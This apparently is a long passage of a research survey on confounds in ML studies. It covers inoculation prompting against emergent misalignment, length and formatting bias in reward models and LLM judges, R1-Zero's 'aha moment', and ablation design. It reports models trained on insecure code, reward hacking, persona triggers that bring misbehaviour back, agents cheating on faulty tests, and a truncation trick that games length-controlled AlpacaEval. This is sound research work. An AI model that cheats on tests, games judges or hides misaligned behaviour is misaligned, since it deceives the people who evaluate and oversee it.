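Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that they had told to love owls. The trained model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. A training prompt about hating owls prevented this increase, but one about loving birds did not. These results can't be explained by the prompts permitting or requesting a love of owls. Tan and colleagues suspect that training had only made the model more likely to mention owls.

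Their best evidence for reduced pressure comes from two invented characters. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish under one of those prompts. "You are Bob" limited the general habit of speaking Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" limited the general habit of writing in capitals, though less than an explicit instruction did. Both prompts are fixed and equally simple, so conditionalization alone doesn't explain why they affect different traits. Neither prompt excuses anything either, but they differ in the behaviour each one already elicits.

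### Irrelevant and rephrased prompts

Riché and Warncke, two members of Tan's team, later wrote *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), which questions how much of the effect comes from the meaning of the prompt. They call a trait conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the trait is substantially stronger with that pattern than across varied prompts without it. They repeated and extended seven set-ups from the two original papers, using weaker models than GPT-4.1, and added two controls.

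One control used an irrelevant training prompt, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." The other replaced the single inoculation prompt with many rephrasings, usually several thousand. These still ask for the trait, and so still excuse it, but the wording varies during training. The table shows how strong the researchers rated their evidence for each effect.

| Set-up | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Rephrasing brings suppressed traits back | Inoculation also weakens the wanted trait |
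|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | strong | strong | strong |
| Spanish and capitals | no, often the opposite | strong | strong |
| Bad medical advice | moderate | strong | strong |
| Insecure code | moderate | strong | strong |
| Reward hacking | moderate | strong | strong |
| Cheating on Python tests | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Toxic Reddit replies | moderate | inconclusive | moderate |

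In the first set-up, Riché and Warncke wanted a model to learn French but not playfulness from answers that showed both. Asking for playfulness in the same words each time suppressed both traits. When the request was phrased in thousands of different ways, most of the French returned and playfulness rose only slightly.

In the emergent misalignment experiments, rephrasing removed all of the protection with insecure code and most of it with reward hacking. This is some evidence against the popular explanation, because thousands of different excuses should protect a model about as well as one. It is also some evidence against the reduced-pressure explanation, unless the rephrasings elicited the trait less strongly. Riché and Warncke accept that varied wording may slow genuine inoculation as well as prevent conditionalization, so the control doesn't cleanly separate the two effects.

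Even changing from one bland prompt to another reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained with Qwen's default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant" showed less of it than models trained and tested with the second prompt. A researcher who changes the prompt between training and testing could therefore report an improvement that comes partly from the change itself.

Some prompts also appear to succeed because they leave the model nothing to learn. If a prompt asks for exactly what the training answers contain, the model may already do it perfectly. The unwanted trait then stays low, but the model doesn't learn anything else from the training either. Riché and Warncke suspect this of several prompts in their own set-ups. Only one of their two prompts worked on insecure code, and it is among those they suspect.

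The failure of irrelevant prompts in Tan's experiment is weaker evidence against these results than it seems. With medical advice and with insecure code, only one of the irrelevant prompts that Riché and Warncke tried had a clear effect, so Tan and colleagues, who tried two, could easily have missed one that works. But each of Riché and Warncke's data points comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between prompts may be due to chance. They think inoculation that works well does so mainly by acting more strongly on the unwanted trait, and they do not claim that conditionalization explains everything.

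A fixed inoculation prompt may hold back wanted traits, so *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep more of those traits when some training examples show them without that prompt. In six set-ups with three seeds each, the researchers took the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted trait, gave them varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of training. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. On average, the models retained more of the wanted trait than after standard inoculation, and showed less of the unwanted trait under prompts that did not ask for it. A control that used the same examples and repetitions, but kept the inoculation prompt on all of them, improved less, so the choice of prompts caused part of the gain.

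### Misbehaviour that returns under other prompts

If inoculation ties a trait to a prompt, the trait should come back when a similar prompt appears. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a legitimate purpose, the control that had seemed to support the popular explanation. The model again gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the questions included a note that the answers were for a class, an average of 7.1% of its answers were misaligned across seven seeds. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note.

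The broad misalignment appeared in the class, which contradicts the popular account. On that account, the model has an innocent reason for its behaviour there, so it might write insecure code but should otherwise behave well. The model also tied misalignment to the general situation even though the training requests varied in wording. However, GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% misaligned answers.

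Another experiment used a more explicit excuse. Its inoculation prompt described the model as giving obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and handling everything else truthfully and helpfully. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers written by another model, then asked it questions unrelated to trivia. With the inoculation prompt present, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned, even though the prompt limited the bad behaviour to trivia.

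The prompts that bring back a trait can be hard to predict. In one test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, and it learned to adopt Hitler's identity when questions had a special format. Without inoculation, it called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt. When tested without a system prompt, nine of them rarely or never called themselves Hitler, but with the inoculation prompt they nearly always did. They did so at substantial rates even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never did so and others did in up to 90% of answers. When the researchers trained with a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned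 only under very similar prompts.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that a model can learn quite precisely how often a trait appears under a prompt. When they replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the unwanted trait fell roughly in proportion under that prompt and stayed low under ordinary prompts. One would expect this if the model learns a separate rate of bad behaviour for the situation the prompt describes.

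Some triggers share few words with the inoculation prompt, which suggests that the model does not tie the trait to the wording alone. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for a better predictor of which prompts act as triggers. They trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of harmful advice, with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the inoculation prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with a malicious one.

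They then compared the model's internal activity just before it answered under each test prompt with its average activity on the training prompts. Answers were more misaligned when the match was closer, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Text similarity between the test prompt and the inoculation prompt predicted misalignment less well, with a correlation of 0.67. In a similar test with capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for internal activity and −0.24 for text similarity. Text similarity may predict poorly there because a prompt that forbids capitals uses much the same words as one that requires them.

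These results suggest that conditionalization depends less on particular words than on how the model represents its situation. The popular explanation, in which the model's reading of the situation also matters, therefore remains possible. But the results are correlations. A prompt such as "You give bad advice" could cause both the internal activity and the bad answers because it is an instruction to give them, and Kwon and colleagues did not alter the activity to see whether the answers changed.

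### Inoculation without a prompt

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, removed the prompt from the method. They trained a set of LoRA weights, called an adapter, on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They froze this adapter and left it attached while they trained a second one on examples that show both the wanted and unwanted traits. Then they discarded the first adapter and kept the second. The frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so training pushes the second less strongly towards learning it.

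In one set-up, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the second by 8, and so on, so that "chat" becomes "jpjd". The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not in the cipher. No prompt could make the untrained model write in the cipher, and inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher in training. With the frozen adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw an unencoded French word in training.

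An adapter doesn't tell the model that a behaviour is allowed, and a cipher doesn't suggest a bad character. The popular explanation therefore doesn't apply to this case, while reduced pressure explains it easily. The argument is weaker for emergent misalignment, because an adapter trained on malicious answers may put the model in much the same internal state as a prompt that calls it malicious. The adapter could then convey something about the situation without words. The success of adapters also doesn't prove that prompts work the same way.

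The controls help estimate the role of conditionalization. A frozen adapter with random weights is present throughout training and removed before the test, yet it had almost no effect in any of the nine set-ups. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, as conditionalization predicts, but suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the proper adapter did. In this version of the method, most of the suppression seems to depend on supplying the right trait.

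Removing the adapter should also remove the trigger, since users can't restore the adapter by writing a prompt. In three set-ups where inoculation prompting left misbehaviour that unexpected prompts could bring back, Riché and colleagues found no new triggers with the basic adapter. Two versions that were more elaborate and preserved more of the wanted trait did leave some. An automated search with another model also found no triggers for the basic adapter, though such searches can miss them. The average advantage of adapters over prompts in suppressing unwanted traits is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide.

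### Whether reinforcement learning is different

Nearly all the evidence against the popular explanation comes from SFT, but Anthropic's result comes from reinforcement learning. There, the model reasons about the request and then produces the behaviour itself instead of imitating given answers, so it may be more likely to treat the request as the reason for what it does.

Dubiński and colleagues studied two of these differences separately, though still with SFT. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong trivia answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and it disappeared under prompts similar or opposite to that one. In a related test, training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

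Adding written reasoning to the training answers seemed to help DeepSeek-V3.1 even more, with misalignment falling from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answers. But misalignment still fell to 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and kept only its empty markers and the final answers, so the content of the reasoning can account for only the remaining drop of about three points.

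The Anthropic team also tried an SFT version of its method. It took recorded episodes of reward hacking, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was acceptable, and trained a model to imitate the episodes. The trained model was still misaligned, especially when it worked as an agent, so permission in the prompt was not enough by itself. The popular explanation could still hold for reinforcement learning, because the model that produced the episodes had hacked without permission and may have left signs of bad intent in them, which a new prompt would not remove.

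Reduced pressure could explain the success in reinforcement learning too. Under GRPO, if a request makes the model cheat successfully in all eight attempts at a problem, every attempt earns the same reward, so training doesn't reinforce cheating. Without the request, the model might cheat in only one of the eight, and training would strongly reinforce that attempt because it earned more than the others. Researchers could test this against the popular explanation by comparing prompts that produce cheating equally often but differ in whether they present it as acceptable.

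In reinforcement learning, the request can also steer the model towards cheating strategies that it would not otherwise have tried. The Anthropic team measured its reduction of 75 to 90% in a test without the inoculation prompt, so the figure does not measure how the model behaves when a user happens to write something similar.

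## Answer length and other traits that raise scores

The measured success of inoculation depended partly on the wording of the test prompt, and a result can also depend on how the answers are scored. A measurement confound occurs when a training method changes a surface trait of the answers, such as their length, that affects the judge's scores or the training loss. Scores can rise because the judge responds to the trait, even though the answers are no better. Training can also produce the trait simply because it affects the loss, and people may then mistake it for a new ability.

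### How much of RLHF's gain came with length

Developers credited RLHF with making answers more helpful, but it also made them longer, which most researchers treated as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came with the extra length. They trained Llama-7B models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, compared by people), Stack (technical answers ranked by users' votes) and RLCD (conversations with machine-generated preferences).

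They sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after RLHF within each bin, which shows the gain that remains at equal length. They also repeated RLHF with a reward that ignored content:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

For WebGPT, the target length $L$ was 156 tokens, so any answer of 156 tokens earned a reward of 1 and any of 78 tokens earned 0.5. A panel of OpenAI models, set up to imitate human annotators, then compared each trained model with the SFT model.

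| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after ordinary RLHF, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

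On WebGPT, almost none of the reward gain from RLHF remained when SFT and RLHF answers of equal length were compared. That estimate is uncertain because few SFT answers were as long as the RLHF ones. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more. The total gain was much smaller, and 15% of it remained at equal length.

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. The last row of the table is evidence that the judges did not simply like long answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and did not beat ordinary SFT answers, while the model trained on the length-only reward averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible, because it discourages repetitive padding and so favours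 longer answers that are more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

The experiment therefore undermines the explanation that answers improved because the reward model had learned what people find helpful, since a reward containing no such information did equally well. It doesn't show that RLHF failed to make answers more helpful.

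The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer matched the recorded preference 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among answers to the same prompt, reward correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and became confident mainly on those where the longer answer was preferred.

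They then removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the new reward model was barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed. On Stack, however, RLHF with the new reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's. These answers beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. So RLHF could improve answers without lengthening them, at least on technical questions.

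These models were small by today's standards, but the problem has persisted. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and length for several newer reward models. Better answers may really be longer, so these correlations do not prove bias. However, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models still respond to length independently of content, and correcting one such bias can redirect training towards another, such as agreement with the user.

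### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily length could change the result. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

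Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

$m$ is the model under test, and $b$ is the baseline. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length has less effect. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. If the model and instruction terms add up to −0.5 and the length term is 0.9, the predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60%. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%.

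With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% when prompts asked for brevity or detail. The rank correlation with users' votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the ranking, which fits the suspicion that some of them had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

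The correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut nearly every answer to a few characters and leave only the best ones whole, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. This truncation raised a GPT-4 model's score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of $\phi$, which reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%.

### Length, formatting and self-preference in newer judges

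Judges now differ in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on two sets of 50 answer pairs. In the first set, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In the second, both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, with headings, lists and bold type. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the shorter or plain one.

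| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so the two negative values may be due to chance. The preference for markdown is much clearer. Every model judge except GPT-4o chose markdown at least 73% of the time, while two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average, so a real gain in readability may not fully explain the preference. A method that teaches a model to use more headings and lists could therefore raise its win rate even after a correction for length. Dubois and colleagues note that other traits can be added as terms in their regression.

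Researchers have also reported that judges favour their own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known solutions and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. To measure bias, researchers therefore count only cases in which the judge's own answer is worse. But a model that fails a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, and would then pick wrong answers no matter who wrote them.

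Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeping the opposing answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemma-2-27B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 43.2%, only 0.9 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more than it gave other models'. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

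The control may also remove some real bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own answers. If the substitute answer comes from one of those models, subtracting the judge's preference for it hides part of the effect. Every judge also ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and the effect became slightly smaller when judges could see who had written each answer. This suggests that the bias may not depend on knowing the author, since a model may simply write in a style that it also rates highly.

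### Longer reasoning and the "aha moment"

In reasoning training, a program can check the final answer, so a judge's preference for length can't raise the score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that answers still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO and no prior SFT. Over the same training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning. In one solution it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and went back over its steps. DeepSeek presented the longer answers and the "aha moment" as evidence that reinforcement learning had led the model to develop reflection by itself.

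Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote "wait", "Aha" and suggestions to verify the problem before any reinforcement learning. Most other base models they tested reflected in this way too. R1-Zero did so more often, so training had strengthened an existing habit. To see whether the habit helped, they sampled 100 answers from R1-Zero to each problem on which it sometimes reflected. On nearly half of these problems, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

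Liu and colleagues also found a possible cause of the growing length in GRPO's loss. Leaving out clipping, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} w_{i,t}\right)$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $w_{i,t}$ and $A_i$ are the token's probability ratio and the answer's advantage, as in the clipping formula. Dividing by $n_i$ spreads the advantage over the answer. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For correct answers the effect is reversed, so training favours the short ones.

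Some groups had seen answers get longer with PPO, whose formula does not divide by answer length. But Liu and colleagues checked five open-source PPO programs and found that all of them did divide by it. They suspect that developers carried this over from pretraining, where it does no harm, much like the averaging fault in OpenRLHF's SFT code.

To test the effect, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version that divides by a constant instead of by answer length. Answers became longer under both methods while the reward was rising quickly. When progress slowed, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers. The length term can therefore explain the later growth but not the early growth. Dr. GRPO also omits GRPO's division of the advantages by their standard deviation within the group, so the comparison does not completely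 isolate the length term.

R1-Zero's answers give a further reason to doubt that the length term caused most of the growth in answer length. If it had, one would expect wrong answers to have grown faster than correct ones, but both grew about eightfold. According to Liu and colleagues, R1-Zero's correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, against 621 for the base model, and its wrong ones 8,206, against 1,039. This is only suggestive, because R1-Zero solved many harder problems that the base model had failed, and these need longer solutions.

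Later papers disagree about the size of the effect. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is minor in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance in each step, but larger in GSPO, a related algorithm. There is also no neutral replacement for the division. DAPO averages over all the tokens in a group of answers, but *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that this makes the weight of correct and wrong answers depend on their lengths. If the wrong answers are on average twice as long, each one counts twice as much as a correct one. Dr. GRPO makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

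### Whether changes of course help

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for "aha moments" in more than a million solutions that Qwen2.5 and Llama models wrote at different stages of GRPO training. They had GPT-4o mark each solution in which the model abandoned one approach for another. Only about 6% contained such a change, and changes did not become more frequent or more useful as training went on. When Qwen2.5-1.5B changed course on mathematics problems, it was right 14% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise.

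Much of that gap exists because models change course more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared solutions to the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to 8. The remaining gap does not show that changing course does harm, because a model may change course only after an attempt has gone wrong.

They also prompted the model to reconsider after it had answered, which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.2% to 40.6%. Reconsidering can evidently help, even if spontaneous changes of approach rarely do. But the prompt also asked the model to work step by step, so a second pass that asked only for step-by-step work would be a useful control.

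### When length is a real cause of quality

A longer answer can be better because it has room for a warning, a calculation, or a step that a shorter answer would omit. If training improves answers by making them more complete, length is part of how the method works, and comparing answers at equal length removes some of the true effect. A flat length-controlled score is therefore weak evidence that a method did nothing useful. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their length-controlled win rate assumes one wants to compare answers as if they were equally long.

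Changing length and content separately can show which of them a judge rewards. Besides his expanded answers, Soumik used 25 pairs in which one answer was cut off before the end. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to reward completeness but not padding, which would mean they were responding to content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) similarly separates the amount of information in an answer from its other merits, and tests this distinction with prompts that ask for either trivial or relevant detail.

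A natural control for a training method is to ask the untrained model for answers as long as the trained model's. If these answers win as often as the trained model's, the training has added little beyond what asking for longer answers would. If they win less often, the trained model must be using the extra words better.

Researchers can vary answer length directly when they train models to reason. Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the answers' length and the score jumped. The extra room probably helped, but the jump doesn't show that the model used the room for reflection.

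*First Try Matters* separates the two more carefully. The researchers cut worked solutions off after the correct answer had appeared one to six times, and trained models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on solutions where the answer appeared six times scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on solutions where it appeared once. But 3.75 of those points came from getting the first answer right more often, and only 0.3 from correcting it afterwards.

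## What a good ablation looks like

The researchers behind *First Try Matters* could separate longer solutions from self-correction because they controlled what the training solutions contained. Most published ablations are simpler. They take one ingredient out of a method and report how far the score falls, which answers only one of three questions:

- Removing an ingredient from the full method shows whether the method needs it.
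- Adding the ingredient alone to the baseline shows whether it is enough.
- Manipulating the alleged cause directly, while the rest of the method stays in place, shows whether the ingredient works for the stated reason. Shuffled data, random rewards and irrelevant prompts all do this.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass, and forbade them to cheat. Few agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, a third cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, so either teamwork or that sentence could have caused the cheating. Vaid therefore tested each without the other.

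| Share of agents that cheated | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7% | 44% |
| In a team, empty record | 6% | 33% |

The sentence, unlike the team, was enough to produce cheating. The four figures come from three experiments with slightly different sets of problems, so the gap between 44% and 33% may mean little.

### Batch normalisation and the instability it was said to cure

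The best-known direct manipulation concerns batch normalisation, a technique that made neural networks much easier to train. It rescales a layer's inputs to have a mean of zero and a variance of one within each batch of examples. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced it in 2015, said it works by reducing internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Later layers have to keep adjusting to this change.

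Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, use this as an example of speculation that readers mistook for an explanation. The original paper never said how to measure the shift, yet a later paper called the problem "well-known". They also criticize Steinhardt's own earlier work, which explained a result by a lack of "coverage" without defining the word. They point to the dropout paper as a better model because it kept its long speculation about a likeness to sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation".

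In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalisation improves training by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained an image-recognition network with batch normalisation and added random noise after each normalising layer, changing the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised network without noise, and much better than the network without normalisation. Stable inputs therefore cannot explain most of batch normalisation's advantage.

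They also measured the shift by how much a layer's gradient changes when earlier layers are updated. Networks with batch normalisation often had as much of this shift as plain networks, or more, so it is doubtful that batch normalisation reduces the alleged cause at all.

When Santurkar and colleagues added the same noise to the plain network, it did not train at all, so unstable inputs can do serious harm. The experiment shows that batch normalisation helps for some reason other than stabilising inputs, but it does not show that stability is unimportant.

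Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that a gradient remains a good guide over a longer step and training can use higher learning rates. They tested other ways of normalising that left the inputs less stable than in a plain network, and these also smoothed the loss and helped about as much. Smoothness and good training went together in these tests, but none of them changed smoothness alone. The theory also depends on conditions, and *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) says that batch normalisation can considerably reduce the size of the relevant gradients "in certain situations". *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the evidence against covariate shift but explains the benefit differently, saying that the technique lets training adjust the length and the direction of the weights separately.

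### How much of DPO's effect toxic neurons explain

An explanation can also be right about part of an effect. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model. They found neurons that push its output towards insults and swearing, then used DPO to make its text less abusive. DPO barely changed the model's weights, but these toxic neurons became less active. They concluded that the model still had the neurons but had learned to bypass them, and showed that reactivating them brought the toxicity back.

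The workshop paper *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* estimated that this explains 31.8% of the improvement. The estimate is based on how far each neuron's activity pointed in the direction that distinguishes toxic text inside the network.

The full study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), gives lower figures from a more direct test called activation patching. The researchers took the model from before DPO, set its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO, and changed nothing else. They then scored the toxicity of the model's text from 0 to 1. The last two columns of the table show how much of DPO's improvement patching reproduced, for these neurons and for four much larger groups.

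| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons | Four large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |

The toxic neurons do become less active, and this reduces toxicity, so the explanation is incomplete rather than false. It is much less complete for Llama and Gemma than for the model it was developed on.

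The last column is weaker evidence for the new account than it looks. Yang and colleagues included a neuron in the four groups only if DPO had changed its activity in a way that lowered toxicity, and more than half of all neurons met this condition. Patching them was therefore bound to lower toxicity, and could lower it more than DPO did because it left out the neurons whose changes had raised toxicity.

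A second experiment avoids this circularity by not using the DPO model. It changed the activity of 55% of the neurons by only 1%, lowering it in neurons that pointed towards toxicity and raising it in those that pointed away. All four models ended up at most as toxic as after DPO, but became slightly worse at continuing ordinary text. Tiny changes spread across the network are therefore enough to reduce toxicity this much, though DPO may not make the same ones.

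Patching the toxic neurons' activity from the DPO model into the original model tests what their change does alone. Restoring their old activity in the DPO model would test whether DPO needs them to change. The two tests could attribute different shares of DPO's effect to these neurons, because a neuron's effect depends on what the other neurons are doing.

### When ingredients interact

The same thing happens with the parts of a training method. Suppose a method combines better data with a new loss, and a researcher trains models with both, with each alone, and with neither.

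| Score | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 50 | 50 |
| Better data | 50 | 60 |

Removing the better data from the full method costs 10 points, and so does removing the new loss. A table of removals would therefore "explain" 20 points of a 10-point gain. Adding either ingredient alone to the baseline gains nothing, which would suggest that neither matters. In fact each works only with the other. The interaction measures this:

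$$60 - 50 - 50 + 50 = 10$$

It is zero when the ingredients' separate effects simply add up. Here it accounts for the whole gain.

Ingredients can also substitute for each other. If either one alone raises the score from 50 to 60, and both together also give 60, then removing just one doesn't change the score. A researcher who tested only single removals would call both useless, although removing both would lower the score to 50.

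Vaid's results may show a mild case of this. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, and the instructions explained acceptance, 81 of 84 agents cheated. Without the labels, 74 did, and without the explanation, 68 did. In a separate experiment that left out both, 54 cheated. The count was 7 lower without the labels and 13 lower without the explanation, a total of 20, but 27 lower without both, as one would expect if the labels and the explanation partly substitute for each other. With groups this small, however, chance could easily produce the difference.

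Averaging each ingredient's contribution over the possible orders of adding them, as with the two software faults, makes the shares add up correctly. In the invented example, each ingredient gets 5 points. But the average doesn't show the main finding, that adopting only one ingredient brings no gain.

Each added ingredient doubles the number of runs needed to test every combination. Five ingredients have 32 combinations, or 96 runs with three seeds each. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple difference also takes twice as many runs of each combination, because an interaction combines four averages instead of two. A sensible compromise is to test all combinations of the ingredients that are supposed to work together, and to remove or add the others one at a time.

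### A study of an invented method

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop agreeing with users' mistakes. Ordinary SFT uses examples in which a user states a wrong opinion and the model answers correctly. In a new method, critique tuning, each example answer begins with two sentences criticising the user's opinion. On questions where the user is wrong, critique tuning produces correct answers 70% of the time, compared with 62% for SFT. The developer says the model improved because it learned to check users' claims.

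At least two other explanations fit. The model may have learned to contradict users whether or not they are right, or the extra sentences may help by letting it compute more before it answers, regardless of their content. Kaplan (2026) found something similar to the second in a model trained on harmful medical advice, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Reasoning before answering hid most of the harm in the model's answers. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much, though that estimate is uncertain.

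The developer can separate the explanations by adding two training conditions and one test. The first condition swaps the critiques between examples, so that each criticises an opinion the user did not state. The second replaces each critique with an equally long, neutral restatement of the question. The test uses questions on which the user is right.

| Result | If the model checks claims | If it contradicts users | If it needs room |
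|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with swapped critiques | mostly gone | remains | remains |
| Gain with neutral restatements | none | none | remains |
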